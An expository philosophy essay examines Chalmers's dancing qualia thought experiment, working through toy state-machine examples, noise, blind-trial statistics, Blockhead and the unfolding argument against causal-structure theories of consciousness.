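# Can a subject notice a switch between functionally equivalent circuits?

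## What is switched, and what stays the same?

The dancing qualia argument is a thought experiment about whether the material of a brain affects conscious experience. David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines a person whose head contains two circuits that do exactly the same job, one made of neurons and one of silicon, with a switch that selects between them. Suppose a red apple looks blue to the person whenever the silicon circuit is running. Flipping the switch back and forth should then make the apple's colour "dance" between red and blue. But because the circuits do the same job, the person goes on talking and acting as if nothing had happened. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that someone could pay full attention to the apple, have its look change from red to blue, and be unable to notice. He concludes that the experience would not change,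 and that experience in general depends on how the parts of a system work together, whatever their material.

### Experience and functional organization

"Qualia" is the philosophers' word for what an experience is like for the one who has it, such as the look of red or the feel of a headache. Philosophers such as C. I. Lewis once used it for the qualities of sense-data, the mental items that, on their view, people perceive directly. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, by the second half of the twentieth century the word no longer implied that theory and had become a synonym for "phenomenal character", or what-it-is-like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it is difficult to deny that there are qualia in this broad sense, but people disagree about what they depend on.

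Chalmers's answer is functional organization, the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. To specify one, he says, you need three things:

- a number of components;
- for each component, a number of possible states;
- rules of dependency, which fix how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the previous states.

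In symbols, write sᵢ(t) for the state of component i at time t, x(t) for the input and y(t) for the output. The rules then have the form

sᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t)) and y(t + 1) = g(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t)).

The functional organization consists only of the number n, the range of states for each component, and the functions f₁ to fₙ and g. It does not include what the components are made of. For example, a system might have three parts, each either on or off, with the third coming on exactly when the other two were both on a moment earlier. Three electrical relays can carry this out. So can three people with flags, provided the third person would also keep the flag down whenever the rule requires it, even in cases that never come up, because the rules cover what the parts would do as well as what they actually do. Philosophers call the material that carries out an organization its substrate,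 so the relays and the people with flags are two substrates for one organization.

Any physical system has many functional organizations, depending on how finely we divide it. Chalmers gives the coarse example of dividing a brain into just its two hemispheres. Two people could share that organization and behave completely differently. He therefore considers only divisions fine enough to determine the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. He thinks the level of individual neurons is probably fine enough for a brain, and a coarser level might be too.

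Two systems are functional isomorphs when they share their organization at such a grain and are in corresponding states at the same time. The second condition rules out cases like a sleeping twin, who might have the same wiring as his waking brother but doesn't share his experiences.

The grain clause makes sameness of behaviour part of the definition of an isomorph. We don't need an experiment to find out whether a silicon isomorph of a person would say what the person would say in the same circumstances, because a system that said something different would not be an isomorph.

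Chalmers defends the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same kind. Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that this principle is a conditional. It is compatible with the view that the laws of nature allow only neurons, glia and the like to do the work of a brain. On that view, silicon isomorphs of people cannot exist, and the principle implies nothing about silicon. Chalmers accepts this, replying that if chips can't duplicate what neurons do, they are irrelevant to whether the principle is true.

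*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) keeps the principle but requires theorists to identify the relevant organization from the system's own dynamics and test it by intervention, instead of postulating it at a convenient level of abstraction.

### Absent and inverted qualia

Organizational invariance could be false in two ways. In the first, called the absent qualia hypothesis, an isomorph of a conscious person might have all the right processing but no experience at all. Ned Block's best-known illustration imagines the population of China organized to play the part of a brain, and John Searle suggested that water-pipes could have the right organization too. Both expected readers to find it absurd that such a system should feel anything.

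The isomorph might instead be conscious but have different experiences from the person's. On the inverted qualia hypothesis, it sorts tomatoes from blueberries exactly as the person does and calls the tomatoes red, but when it looks at them it has the sort of experience the person has when looking at blueberries. Ross's *Spectrum Inversion* describes two such subjects, Nonvert and Invert, whose colour experiences differ but have the same causal relations to stimuli, other mental states and behaviour.

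Chalmers thinks that intuitions about such cases don't settle the question. A conscious nation sounds absurd, but so does the idea that a hundred billion neurons produce consciousness, even though they do.

He also grants that there may be no contradiction in a silicon duplicate that sees blue where the person sees red, or sees nothing. The dispute is about nomological possibility, meaning possibility under the actual laws of nature, which is narrower than freedom from contradiction. One can coherently describe a universe without relativity, but the description is no evidence against Einstein. Similarly, a coherent description of absent qualia doesn't show that they could occur under those laws.

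This presupposes that laws connect physical systems with experiences. In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) list among the argument's background assumptions that physical facts do not logically determine the facts about consciousness, but that in our world the two are connected by laws. If those laws involve only functional organization, changing the substrate changes nothing in experience, but it might if they involve carbon or some detail of neural chemistry.

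### From a series of brains to a switch

Nobody can notice an inversion that stays fixed. The person sees red and the isomorph sees blue, but both say "red", and neither can observe the other's experience. Van Heuveln and colleagues explain that this case is hard to argue against because a subject may be unable to characterize a single colour experience by itself, but can characterize how one colour experience relates to another. Chalmers therefore needs a way to give one subject both experiences.

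He starts by assuming what he wants to refute. Let there be a person who has a red experience on looking at an apple, and a silicon isomorph of that person who has a blue one. Between the two he constructs a series of intermediate systems. In the first, a chip takes the place of a single neuron and performs the same local function. Tiny transducers convert the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital form, and convert the chip's results back again. In the next, chips take the place of two neighbouring neurons and exchange digital signals directly, so the transducers between them can go. The silicon region grows until no neurons remain. Since every chip does what its neuron did, every system in the series is a functional isomorph of every other. (Chalmers has a separate argument about what would happen to experience over such a gradual replacement; the switching case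 needs the series only for its intermediate members.)

Chalmers added the switch to an existing kind of story, in which something else takes over from a person's brain cells. Zenon Pylyshyn, replying to Searle in 1980, imagined chips replacing brain cells until the owner, if Searle were right, would go on speaking as before but mean nothing by it. Steven Savitt returned to the subject in 1982. Cuda (1985), also arguing with Searle, imagined homunculi taking over from the neurons of a man called Fred in a series of operations.

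To install the switch, Chalmers needs two systems that are physically similar but differ significantly in experience. He considers the systems in the series where chips have replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent, and so on up to 90. Including the two ends, there are eleven systems, separated by ten steps. If every step were too small to notice, ten unnoticeable steps would lead from red to blue, and Chalmers says that red and blue are too far apart for that. At least one pair of neighbouring systems must therefore differ significantly in experience, although at most a tenth of their parts differ.

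By "significantly" he means enough that a person who had both experiences would notice the difference. But in the switching case, a person has both experiences and notices nothing. If the test were whether that person notices the switch, no difference between isomorphs could count as significant, and the argument could not continue. The workable reading is that the difference is as large as those that people with ordinary brains notice when, say, a light changes colour in front of them.

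For simplicity, Chalmers supposes that he sees red and a system named Bill sees blue, though the reasoning would also work if Bill's experience were closer to red. They differ physically only in one small region, where Chalmers has neurons and Bill has a silicon circuit. A surgeon builds a copy of Bill's circuit and puts it in Chalmers's head as a backup. The backup receives the same signals as the neural circuit, which keeps the two in step, but a switch where the circuits connect to the rest of the brain lets only one of them affect it at a time.

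Before the switch is flipped, Chalmers presumably still sees red, because the silicon backup plays no part in his processing. After the flip, the silicon circuit does the processing and the neural one is idle. Chalmers is now physically the same as Bill, except for the idle neural tissue, which affects nothing and could be destroyed. Bill sees blue, so Chalmers now sees blue too. If the surgeon flips the switch back, Chalmers sees red again.

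The subject's functional organization develops exactly as it would have if the surgeon had not flipped the switch, so he doesn't flinch, exclaim, or lose track of what he was saying.

### The argument, premise by premise

Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, states Chalmers's companion argument about gradual replacement as two premises: if absent qualia are possible, then fading qualia are possible, and fading qualia are not possible. The switching argument has the same structure, but stating it at more length makes its parts easier to examine.

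1. Suppose that organizational invariance is false, so that under the actual laws of nature a person and a functional isomorph of that person could have significantly different experiences.
2. Then, somewhere in the series between them, two systems differ in at most a tenth of their parts and still differ significantly in experience.
3. A surgeon could in principle install the circuit in which they differ as a backup, and flipping the switch would significantly change the subject's experience.
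4. The flip leaves the subject's functional organization just as it would otherwise have been, so the subject cannot notice a change.
5. **The noticing principle:** a rational, attentive subject can notice a significant change in their own experience.
6. The subject is rational and attentive throughout.
7. The subject therefore both can and cannot notice the change. The supposition in 1 is false, and functional isomorphs have the same kind of experience.

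The same steps work against absent qualia. In that version the switch takes the subject from vivid experience to tepid experience and back.

An opponent has most reason to challenge the noticing principle. Without it, the story describes a person whose experience changes without their ever finding out, which isn't a contradiction. Chalmers doesn't claim to prove the principle. He calls the whole argument a plausibility argument and allows that someone could still defend inverted qualia by accepting that consciousness and cognition can be this disconnected, though he thinks that would be very hard to accept.

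Even if we grant the noticing principle, it does not rule out every difference between isomorphs. The most instructive exception is a very mild inversion. Suppose the silicon isomorph sees a slightly darker red where the person sees dark red. There may be nine shades between these two reds such that nobody can tell any shade from the next. Each of the ten steps in the series of systems from the person to the isomorph could then match one step between shades. Neighbouring systems would not differ noticeably, so we would expect a subject switched between them to notice nothing.

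If the surgeon could swap a fifth or a quarter of the brain at once, the argument would fail only for inversions made up of four or five unnoticeable changes. Chalmers stops short of swapping half, because one could reasonably say that so large a flip creates a new person, whose failure to notice a change would not be odd. He also replies that colour experience probably depends mostly on a small area of the visual cortex. If so, the surgeon can replace that whole area at once while leaving nearly all of the brain alone, and the argument then covers even the mildest noticeable inversion. He adds that a world that allowed only tiny inversions would be oddly arbitrary, and that such slight differences would hardly matter to his conclusion. The reply about the visual cortex seems the strongest, though it depends on how the brain happens to be organised.

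The switch also can't test every pair of isomorphs. A circuit from a system that runs much faster or slower won't work in an ordinary brain, so the experiment needs a version of that system that runs at the brain's speed. This leaves open whether a difference in speed alone could invert colours. A switch can't change a subject's past either, so the argument doesn't rule out the idea that a person born in the Southern Hemisphere has green experiences where a physical twin born in the North has red ones. Chalmers considers both ideas coherent but unmotivated, which seems right.

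### Three things "notice" could mean

When a driver notices a traffic light changing in the ordinary way, the light changes and the driver experiences the change, judges that it has happened, and could report it. In the switching case, some of these may be present without the others, so it matters which of them the premises are about.

The flip would not change what the subject *reports*. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because an isomorph has the same behavioural dispositions, and the subject after the flip has the organization they would have had without it. For example, a subject who would have said "still red" without the flip also says it after the flip.

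Chalmers treats separately the question of whether the subject would *judge* that something had changed, perhaps without saying so. If a judgment is a functional state, defined by what it does within the system, then the switch adds no new judgment because it adds no new functional state. Even if judgments are not functional states, Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that swapping equivalent circuits would produce the thought "My qualia just flipped", since nothing in the brain's processing would correspond to it. This is a claim about the nature of thought, and it goes beyond the definition of an isomorph.

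Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that Chalmers needs some system to experience the difference when the circuits are switched, but gives no argument that any does. They call the subject Bob and give the two arrangements separate names. CarboBob is Bob's body and brain running on the original visual cortex, and SiliBob is the same body and brain running on the silicon one. CarboBob experiences red and SiliBob experiences blue, so the switch brings a change of experience, but it doesn't follow that either of them experiences a change. If one person walks out of a warm room and another walks into a cold one, neither has felt the temperature drop. Van Heuveln and colleagues don't insist that Bob is two people, because they think any verdict on how many individuals there are would beg the question.

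The argument faces different difficulties on the three readings, because "notice" has to mean the same thing in the premise that the subject cannot notice (4) and in the noticing principle (5). If it means reporting, premise 4 is safe, but the noticing principle becomes the claim that every significant change in experience can be expressed in speech or action, and a defender of inverted qualia has no obvious reason to grant that. If it means experiencing a change, the noticing principle sounds close to a truism, although van Heuveln and colleagues would dispute even that for Bob. Premise 4 then loses its support, because keeping the same organization rules out an experience of change only if experience follows organization, which is what Chalmers set out to show. Judgment is the most promising reading for Chalmers. It is close enough to experience that a failure to judge correctly looks like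 a real failure of self-knowledge, and close enough to the brain's workings that one can argue, without assuming the conclusion, that the flip does not change it.

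## Could the switch show in anything the subject says or does?

The switch could not show in anything the subject says or does, because functional isomorphs behave alike by definition. People can easily misjudge how much this definition covers, and a system small enough to write down completely makes its scope clearer.

### A network with three units

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) writes the rules of a simple machine in the form (S, I) → (S′, O′). This means that a machine in state S that receives input I goes into state S′ and produces output O′.

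Take a device with three such units in a row. A sensor faces a lamp, which gives long-wave (reddish) light, short-wave (bluish) light or no light, and the sensor passes on which of these it receives. Next comes a colour unit with two states, P and Q. It follows this table and passes its new state on:

| Old state of the colour unit | Signal from the sensor | New state |
|---|---|---|
| P or Q | long | P |
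| P or Q | short | Q |
| P | dark | P |
| Q | dark | Q |

Last comes a report unit, which stores the latest signal from the colour unit and compares the next one with it:

| Stored signal | New signal | Report |
|---|---|---|
| P | P | "still red" |
| P | Q | "now blue" |
| Q | Q | "still blue" |
| Q | P | "now red" |

The report unit has words for a change. If it never mentions the switch, that isn't for lack of vocabulary.

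The colour unit can be built in two versions. In the neural version, P is rapid firing and Q is slow firing. In the silicon version, P is a high voltage and Q is a low one. Converters at the edges ensure that the report unit receives the same signal for P from either version. Both versions always receive the sensor's signals, and a switch determines which one is connected to the report unit.

We can run the device twice with the same sequence of lights, starting with everything in P. In the first run nobody touches the switch. In the second, someone flips it to silicon just before step 3 and back to neurons just before step 5.

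| Step | Light | First run: unit in use | Report | Second run: unit in use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | long | neural, P | "still red" | neural, P | "still red" |
| 2 | dark | neural, P | "still red" | neural, P | "still red" |
| 3 | dark | neural, P | "still red" | silicon, P | "still red" |
| 4 | short | neural, Q | "now blue" | silicon, Q | "now blue" |
| 5 | dark | neural, Q | "still blue" | neural, Q | "still blue" |
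| 6 | long | neural, P | "now red" | neural, P | "now red" |

The reports match at every step. At step 4 the device reports a change in both runs because the light has changed. So the claim is that whatever happens after a flip would also have happened without the flip, even if it includes a change.

The same reasoning applies to a system of any size. Suppose that at some moment all the parts in the two runs are in corresponding states and receive the same inputs. The rules, none of which depends on the position of the switch, then put every part into corresponding states at the next moment and produce the same outputs. The surroundings respond to those outputs in the same way, so the next inputs match too, and the argument repeats for every later moment. Even critics of the dancing qualia argument accept this part. Van Heuveln and colleagues reason that Bob reports no change when somebody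 flips the switch, because he would report none if it were left alone.

A human subject's outputs include speech, pupil responses, hesitations, reaction times and any choices made when matching paint samples. Agreeing in advance to "press the button if the apple ever looks different" wouldn't reveal the switch, because the subject would press the button after a flip only if they would have pressed it without one. The rules also cover what the parts would do in situations that never arise, so the guarantee of identical behaviour extends to answers to questions nobody asks. But the guarantee covers only behaviour, and two systems that behave alike may still be organized differently inside.

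If the subject did cry out at the flip, the right conclusion would be that the surgeon had installed the wrong circuit.

### What the surgeon has to get right

For the swap to go unreported, the circuits must not only share a table but also be in corresponding states when the switch moves. Suppose that in the second run the silicon unit had entered Q before step 3. The light is off, so the unit stays in Q, and the report unit, which has P stored, reports "now blue" in the dark. At step 4 the short-wave light comes on and the device reports "still blue" when it should have reported "now blue". After that the two runs agree again, because the light has put both units into the same state. A mismatch therefore shows only where a circuit's past affects what it does next, which in a brain is probably almost everywhere.

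In Chalmers's set-up, the shared inputs are meant to keep the backup in the right state. He also mentions a version in which the backup is completely isolated until the flip, and says this would change a few details but not the moral. Presumably one of those details is that someone would have to put the backup into the right state first.

Daniel Dennett's story *Where Am I?* describes a switch that doesn't show and a later one that does. The narrator's brain sits in a vat in Houston and controls his body by radio. Technicians have built a computer duplicate of the brain, which receives the same signals from the body, and installed a master switch that selects which of the two is in control. The narrator flips it back and forth and notices no difference except a click. Even when he flips it in the middle of a sentence, he continues without a pause. Much later, the brain and computer drift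 slightly out of step, and the gap widens because each now takes in the same input in a slightly different state. Soon the one not in control listens in horror as its own voice says things it didn't mean. At the next flip it takes over and immediately shouts with relief. This switch shows because the brain and computer are no longer in corresponding states, although their materials haven't changed.

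Timing matters for the same reason. If the silicon unit in the toy device responded one step late, the report "now blue" would arrive at step 5 instead of step 4. A description coarse enough to leave out the delay would be too coarse to determine the device's behaviour.

The surgeon also has to prevent side signals, which are effects of the switch that travel outside the circuit's intended outputs. Dennett's click is one, and a lamp on the switch would be another if the subject could see it. A less obvious one is heat, since a chip that warms nearby neurons may alter their firing in a way the original tissue did not.

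A subject who notices a delay or a warm chip has detected a functional difference between the circuits, so they were not isomorphs. A click or a lamp is an outside cue, which would work just as well if the switch were connected to nothing. The subject might then say "the switch has moved, so I suppose the apple looks blue to me now", but they would be inferring this from the click or the warmth, not from how the apple looks.

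### When the brain is noisy

So far, a unit's state and input have determined exactly what it does next, but neurons may not work that way. If chance plays a part in a brain, two runs of the same brain can diverge even when nobody flips a switch, so "just as it would have been without the flip" no longer describes a single course of events.

In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Nir Aides treats it as an open question whether the brain is deterministic. He cites work suggesting that neural noise affects the timing of binocular rivalry, in which the eyes receive different pictures and perception alternates between them. If a neural circuit A and its duplicate B are both subject to chance, they may soon be in different states and produce different outputs, even with the same inputs. A subject switched back and forth between them then receives a patchwork of their outputs,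 which Aides calls ABAB. If circuit A would never produce such a sequence by itself, as might be the case, the alternating arrangement is not an isomorph of A, even though B is.

Aides compares the switching to alternating the frames of two videos. If a program for abstract art runs twice from the same starting point, with some randomness in it, it produces two slightly different films. Each looks fine by itself, but a viewer may easily see that something is wrong when their frames alternate. Aides concedes that the noise people see with their eyes closed, and the ringing of tinnitus, already seem rather like such a patchwork, so a subject might not find the switching odd. He claims only that noticing can't be ruled out in principle.

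The toy device shows that he has a point. Suppose the colour unit is slightly unreliable and has a 1 in 10 chance of slipping into its other state at each step in the dark. With one unit in use, the device reports a change in a tenth of the dark steps. Two such units that both start in P and slip independently have an 18 per cent chance of being in different states after one dark step, and about a 45 per cent chance after five. If someone then starts flipping the switch at every step, the device will report a change in nearly half of the steps. Anyone who read the reports could tell that something had changed, although both units follow the same table with the same probabilities.

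The problem is that the circuits' states no longer match. Chalmers's arrangement gives both circuits the same inputs, which keeps deterministic circuits in corresponding states but lets noisy ones drift apart. His definition of an isomorph is stricter, since it requires corresponding states at the time in question. To meet it, the surgeon could copy the active circuit's state into the idle one just before each flip, or subject both circuits to the same random disturbances. In the toy device, copying brings the chance of a reported change at a flip back to one in ten.

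The drift also doesn't depend on silicon. Two neural circuits that drifted independently would produce the same patchwork, and a subject who noticed it would have learned that the circuits were in different states. So Aides is right that sharing inputs is not enough, and the argument requires a more careful switch than the one Chalmers describes. With that switch, the objection no longer shows how the subject could notice the change.

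The guarantee about behaviour now has to be about chances. Chalmers remarks that simple changes extend his account of machines to ones that work by probability. For the switching case, the condition is

P(report | state, inputs, neural circuit) = P(report | state, inputs, silicon circuit),

for every possible report, state and sequence of inputs. If this holds at each step, and each flip preserves the state, then any longer series of reports is also equally likely with or without flips.

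That is a stricter condition than the literature on brain emulation usually sets. In a roadmap for copying whole brains in software from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, an emulation counts as faithful if it stays within the range of what the original might have done with the same noise or chaos. The roadmap allows this range because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow until two copies behave differently. Chalmers similarly requires a computer model of the brain only to behave as the brain might have behaved if its background noise had been a little different. This isn't quite enough for the switch, because a circuit could stay within the normal range on every occasion and still make some report slightly more frequent than before, and the difference would add up over many occasions.

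### One hundred blind trials

Suppose a subject with a well-made switch takes a test of 100 trials. Before each trial, a coin toss determines whether the neural or the silicon circuit will be in use. The switch makes the same click either way, and nobody in the room knows the result. The subject looks at an apple for as long as they like and then guesses "neural" or "silicon".

The subject may have any habits of guessing whatever. Say that they answer "silicon" with probability q. By the condition above, q is the same whichever circuit is in use, and so the chance of a correct guess is

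½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½.

We should therefore expect 50 correct guesses out of 100, whether the subject always answers "silicon" or thinks hard about every trial. Telling the subject after each trial whether they were right doesn't help them improve, because nothing available to them on the next trial is correlated with the next toss.

The score is exactly 50 in only about 8 per cent of tests, but it falls between 40 and 60 in about 96 per cent. A subject may also happen to exclaim during a trial that the apple has just turned blue. This is compatible with the guarantee, which implies that such exclamations are no more frequent when the switch has moved than when it hasn't.

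A score of 90, by contrast, would be strong evidence that the circuits differed functionally or that a cue had leaked through, and the sensible next step would be to look for the delay, the heat or the badly matched state. Small imperfections would be much harder to find. If a tiny difference let the subject guess correctly 51 per cent of the time, it would take about 10,000 trials for that score to stand two standard deviations above chance. A practical test could therefore never show that two circuits matched perfectly, though in the thought experiment we stipulate that they do.

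### Circuits that run at another speed

The state tables count steps but don't specify how long each one lasts, so a silicon system could go through the same sequence of states as a person while taking a thousand times as long over each. The Future of Humanity Institute allows for this by defining successful emulation as producing the same behaviour, "possibly with a speed difference".

Such a system must run at the brain's speed before the surgeon can use parts from it. A slow colour circuit would still be processing the first glimpse of the apple long after the rest of the brain needed the result, so nobody could conclude anything about colour experience from the subject's complaints.

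The comparison between a person and a slow isomorph therefore has two stages, first from the slow silicon system to one that runs at the brain's speed, and then from that system to the person. The switch tests only the second stage, so an opponent can hold that speed affects experience without having to describe a subject whose colour experiences change back and forth unnoticed. Chalmers's complaint that such a view is unmotivated is an appeal to simplicity, and the subject's failure to report a change at the switch does not support it.

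### What the silence is evidence for

With matched states, matched timing and no side signals, the flip doesn't change the subject's reports, or at least doesn't change their probabilities. The derivation requires no assumptions about experience, so the result holds if the apple still looks red after the flip, if it looks blue, or if the subject's visual experience disappears altogether. It also holds for the toy device, which presumably has no experience.

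The subject's words are therefore no evidence about whether the apple's look changes. Suppose two philosophers watch the trials, one believing that the look changes with every flip and the other that it stays the same. If both accept that the circuits are isomorphs, they must give the same probability to the subject's saying "still red", so hearing it should not change either one's mind. To argue that the look stayed the same, Chalmers also needs the noticing principle.

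## Do behavioural dispositions capture every functional difference?

Behavioural dispositions do not capture every functional difference, because two systems can respond alike to everything that could ever happen to them and still work differently inside. This matters for the switch because Chalmers defines isomorphs by a description fine enough to determine a system's behavioural dispositions, a requirement that can be read in two ways. On a dispositional reading, isomorphs need only have the same dispositions, while on a structural reading they must also match part for part at some level, such as that of neurons.

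Chalmers's wording allows the dispositional reading. Suppose we describe a whole brain as one component with an enormous number of states, and count two physical conditions as the same state whenever the brain would respond identically, from then on, to any possible series of inputs. This description leaves out the neurons but determines every disposition, and it also fits any other system with the same dispositions. So if every description that determines the dispositions is fine enough, anything that would behave like a person in all possible circumstances is an isomorph of that person.

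Chalmers evidently means the structural reading, though. His components are neurons, and he also discusses a variant in which tiny people replace the neurons and then take over one another's jobs, until one person does all the work and keeps a written record of each component's state. He thinks this system would have experiences, which the person need not share, as long as the original causal organization survives among the marks on paper. If only behavioural dispositions mattered, nobody would need to keep a separate record for each component.

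The argument that the subject would not notice the switch is much stronger on the structural reading. If judgments are functional states, that reading rules out a new judgment anywhere, even inside the swapped circuit. On the dispositional reading, we know only that the same inputs lead to the same outputs, and a new judgment might occur in between. This difference matters less when the swapped circuit is small, because the circuit sends the same signals to the rest of the brain, which therefore works as before. Only judgments made inside the circuit are then in doubt.

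### Block's lookup table

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that behaves like an intelligent person by looking up every response in a table. Philosophers now call it Blockhead. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar imagines one built from a spreadsheet program. Surgeons remove a person's brain and connect the body's nerves by radio to a computer, which runs a workbook with a vast number of sheets. Each row of a sheet lists a possible state of all the sense organs, the signals to send to the muscles, and the number of the sheet to open next. At every moment the computer finds the row that matches the current state of the senses, sends the signals and opens the next sheet. The entries ensure that the body behaves, and is disposed to behave, just as it would have with its own brain. Pelczar needs many sheets because a machine with only one would always respond to the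 same input in the same way, and so could never learn.

Such tables grow very quickly with the number of steps. The colour unit in the toy device received one of three signals at each step, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories of ten steps and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ of a hundred. Pelczar accepts that a Blockhead brain would take more resources than the physical universe contains. But even if nobody could build one, the example still shows that dispositions don't determine internal structure.

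In a brain, one patch of tissue contributes to colour vision in many situations, and damage to it can take away colour while sparing much of the rest of sight. No part of the workbook has such a general role. If someone erases a row, the body goes wrong only in one exact situation after one exact history.

Block concluded that a system's intelligence depends on how it produces its behaviour, a doctrine he called psychologism. He said the machine had the intelligence of a toaster. We can reject that claim, as Pelczar does, and still agree that the workbook isn't organized like a brain.

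### A loop and a chain

A much smaller pair of machines illustrates the same point. Each machine receives three inputs, one at a time, each either 0 or 1. After every input it must report the running parity, which is 1 if it has received an odd number of 1s so far and 0 if an even number.

The first machine is recurrent, meaning that it feeds its own state back into itself. It stores a single bit, which starts at 0. When an input arrives, the machine changes the stored bit if the input is 1, leaves it alone if the input is 0, and reports the result. In symbols, with ⊕ for "exactly one of the two is 1",

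r(t) = r(t − 1) ⊕ x(t).

The second machine is feedforward, so its signals only ever move onward. It has two storage cells in a row, both starting at 0. It reports 1 if there is an odd number of 1s among the new input and the two cells. Then the input moves into the first cell, the content of the first moves into the second, and the content of the second drops off the end:

y(t) = x(t) ⊕ x(t − 1) ⊕ x(t − 2).

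Here is what happens with the inputs 1, 0, 1.

| Step | Input | Loop: stored bit on arrival | Loop: report | Chain: two cells on arrival | Chain: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The reports also agree for the other seven possible sequences, since both machines add up the same inputs. But the machines differ internally. Reversing the bit in the loop makes every later report wrong, while reversing the second cell of the chain makes only the next report wrong, because the bad bit then drops off.

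The two circuits also match only for the first three inputs. If the fourth input is another 1, the loop correctly reports 1, but the chain has lost the first input and reports 0. The chain would need 999 cells to handle a thousand inputs, while the loop would still need only one.

### The unfolding argument

Replacing a loop with a chain in this way is called unfolding. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses it against two theories that tie consciousness to a system's causal structure. One is integrated information theory, which uses a quantity Φ to measure how far a system's parts form an integrated whole. Feedforward systems have a Φ of zero and so, according to the theory, no experience. The other is recurrent processing theory, which holds that we see something consciously only when later stages of visual processing send signals back to earlier ones.

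The argument starts from how scientists study consciousness, which is through people's reports and other measurements that reliably go with reports. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward one that approximates its input-output function as closely as we like. No experiment that measures only inputs and outputs can tell the two apart. According to Doerig and colleagues, we also can't start by treating some kind of brain activity as the mark of consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what we are trying to find. So a theory based on causal structure is false if it implies that the feedforward network is conscious, and if it implies that the network isn't conscious, no experiment could confirm that.

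Doerig and colleagues illustrate the point with an operation very like Chalmers's. Surgeons replace the sound-processing areas of someone's brain with a feedforward implant that turns the same incoming nerve signals into the same outgoing ones. The patient still talks about the music of the rain exactly as before. But on the structural reading, the implant isn't an isomorph of the tissue it replaces, so the patient's reports would stay the same despite a large change in functional organization. Chalmers infers that experience would not change, while Doerig and colleagues infer that a theory on which it would change lies outside science.

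Supporters of integrated information theory had already accepted that a feedforward network can match a recurrent one's behaviour. Doerig and colleagues consider this fatal to the theory, but its supporters treat it as a result. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014) includes a recurrent system and a feedforward counterpart that match over at least four time steps, with the counterpart's memory held in a chain of nodes. A later version of the theory, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, adds that computers might in principle emulate everything conscious humans do and yet experience nothing, or nothing like what we experience.

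Other replies concern the premises. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* objects that the two kinds of network match only if they start from the same conditions and run undisturbed, and that they tend to diverge when someone intervenes. Doerig and colleagues treat an electrode pulse as another input, which the unfolded network can be built to handle. This works for any list of interventions we draw up in advance, but not for every possible intervention. In the parity machines, reversing the chain's second cell makes only one report wrong, and no single change to the loop's one bit does that.

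Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, argue that if a theory becomes unscientific by appealing to something that behaviour leaves open, then both integrated information theory and functionalism are unscientific. Functionalists hold that mental states depend on the processing that connects stimulus to response, and Blockhead shows that behaviour doesn't settle what that processing is. They would rather count neural and first-person evidence alongside behaviour, and test theories on humans before applying them to systems very unlike us. They seem right to count evidence beyond behaviour. Scientists who study memory or vision are willing to examine the brain when two models predict the same answers, and it is hard to see why consciousness should be different.

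Doerig and colleagues think their argument doesn't apply to functionalist theories. Their example is global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They sketch a feedforward version in which each layer copies its activity to the next, and other processes can read from any layer. Whether this version keeps the function depends on how we describe the function. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of recurrence. A deep enough feedforward network can mimic recurrence as a feature of an algorithm, but not recurrence as a physical arrangement in which parts constrain each other. So at least one level of description, the algorithm, lies between bare behavioural dispositions and physical structure.

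In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply to the appeal to first-person evidence. They argue that if experience can vary with no measurable effect, we can't trust reports of experience, and integrated information theory is founded on such reports. Their argument is close to Chalmers's objection that dancing qualia would separate consciousness from cognition.

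### Substitutions in general

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, turn this into a problem for nearly every theory. They divide the data o from an experiment into two parts. The prediction data oᵢ concern the system's internal workings, and a theory uses them to predict a set of possible experiences, pred(o). The inference data oᵣ are usually reports, and the experimenter uses them to infer an experience, inf(o). There is a mismatch when

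inf(o) ∉ pred(o),

that is, when the inferred experience is not among those predicted.

A substitution replaces one system with another that gives the same reports (oᵣ) but for which the theory predicts an incompatible experience. Swapping one parity machine for the other would be a substitution for a theory that ascribes experience to loops but not to chains. Since the reports are the same, the experimenter infers the same experience in both cases, and the theory's prediction must conflict with at least one of these inferences. One conflict isn't serious, because the inference could be wrong. But Kleiner and Hoel prove that if internal data can vary freely while reports stay fixed, there is a substitution for every possible report. In that case, either every inference is wrong or the theory is already false.

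Making predictions depend strictly on reports doesn't help. If some function f determines the prediction data from the reports, so that oᵢ = f(oᵣ) for all conceivable data, then no experiment could falsify a theory that hasn't already been falsified. Kleiner and Hoel contrast this with temperature, which can be read from a thermometer without measuring molecular motion, whereas with consciousness the physical system supplies both sets of data.

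The two readings of Chalmers's grain run into different halves of this dilemma. For someone who believes that neurons give red and silicon gives blue, the switch itself is a substitution, with "still red" as the report both times. Organizational invariance avoids that one. On the structural reading, however, it faces others, since replacing a brain with a workbook would keep the reports and change the organization. On the dispositional reading, no swap that preserves dispositions could count against it. Experimenters who judge experience by those same dispositions could then never find it wrong. (The fit is loose, because a few reports in a laboratory are far less than a full set of dispositions.)

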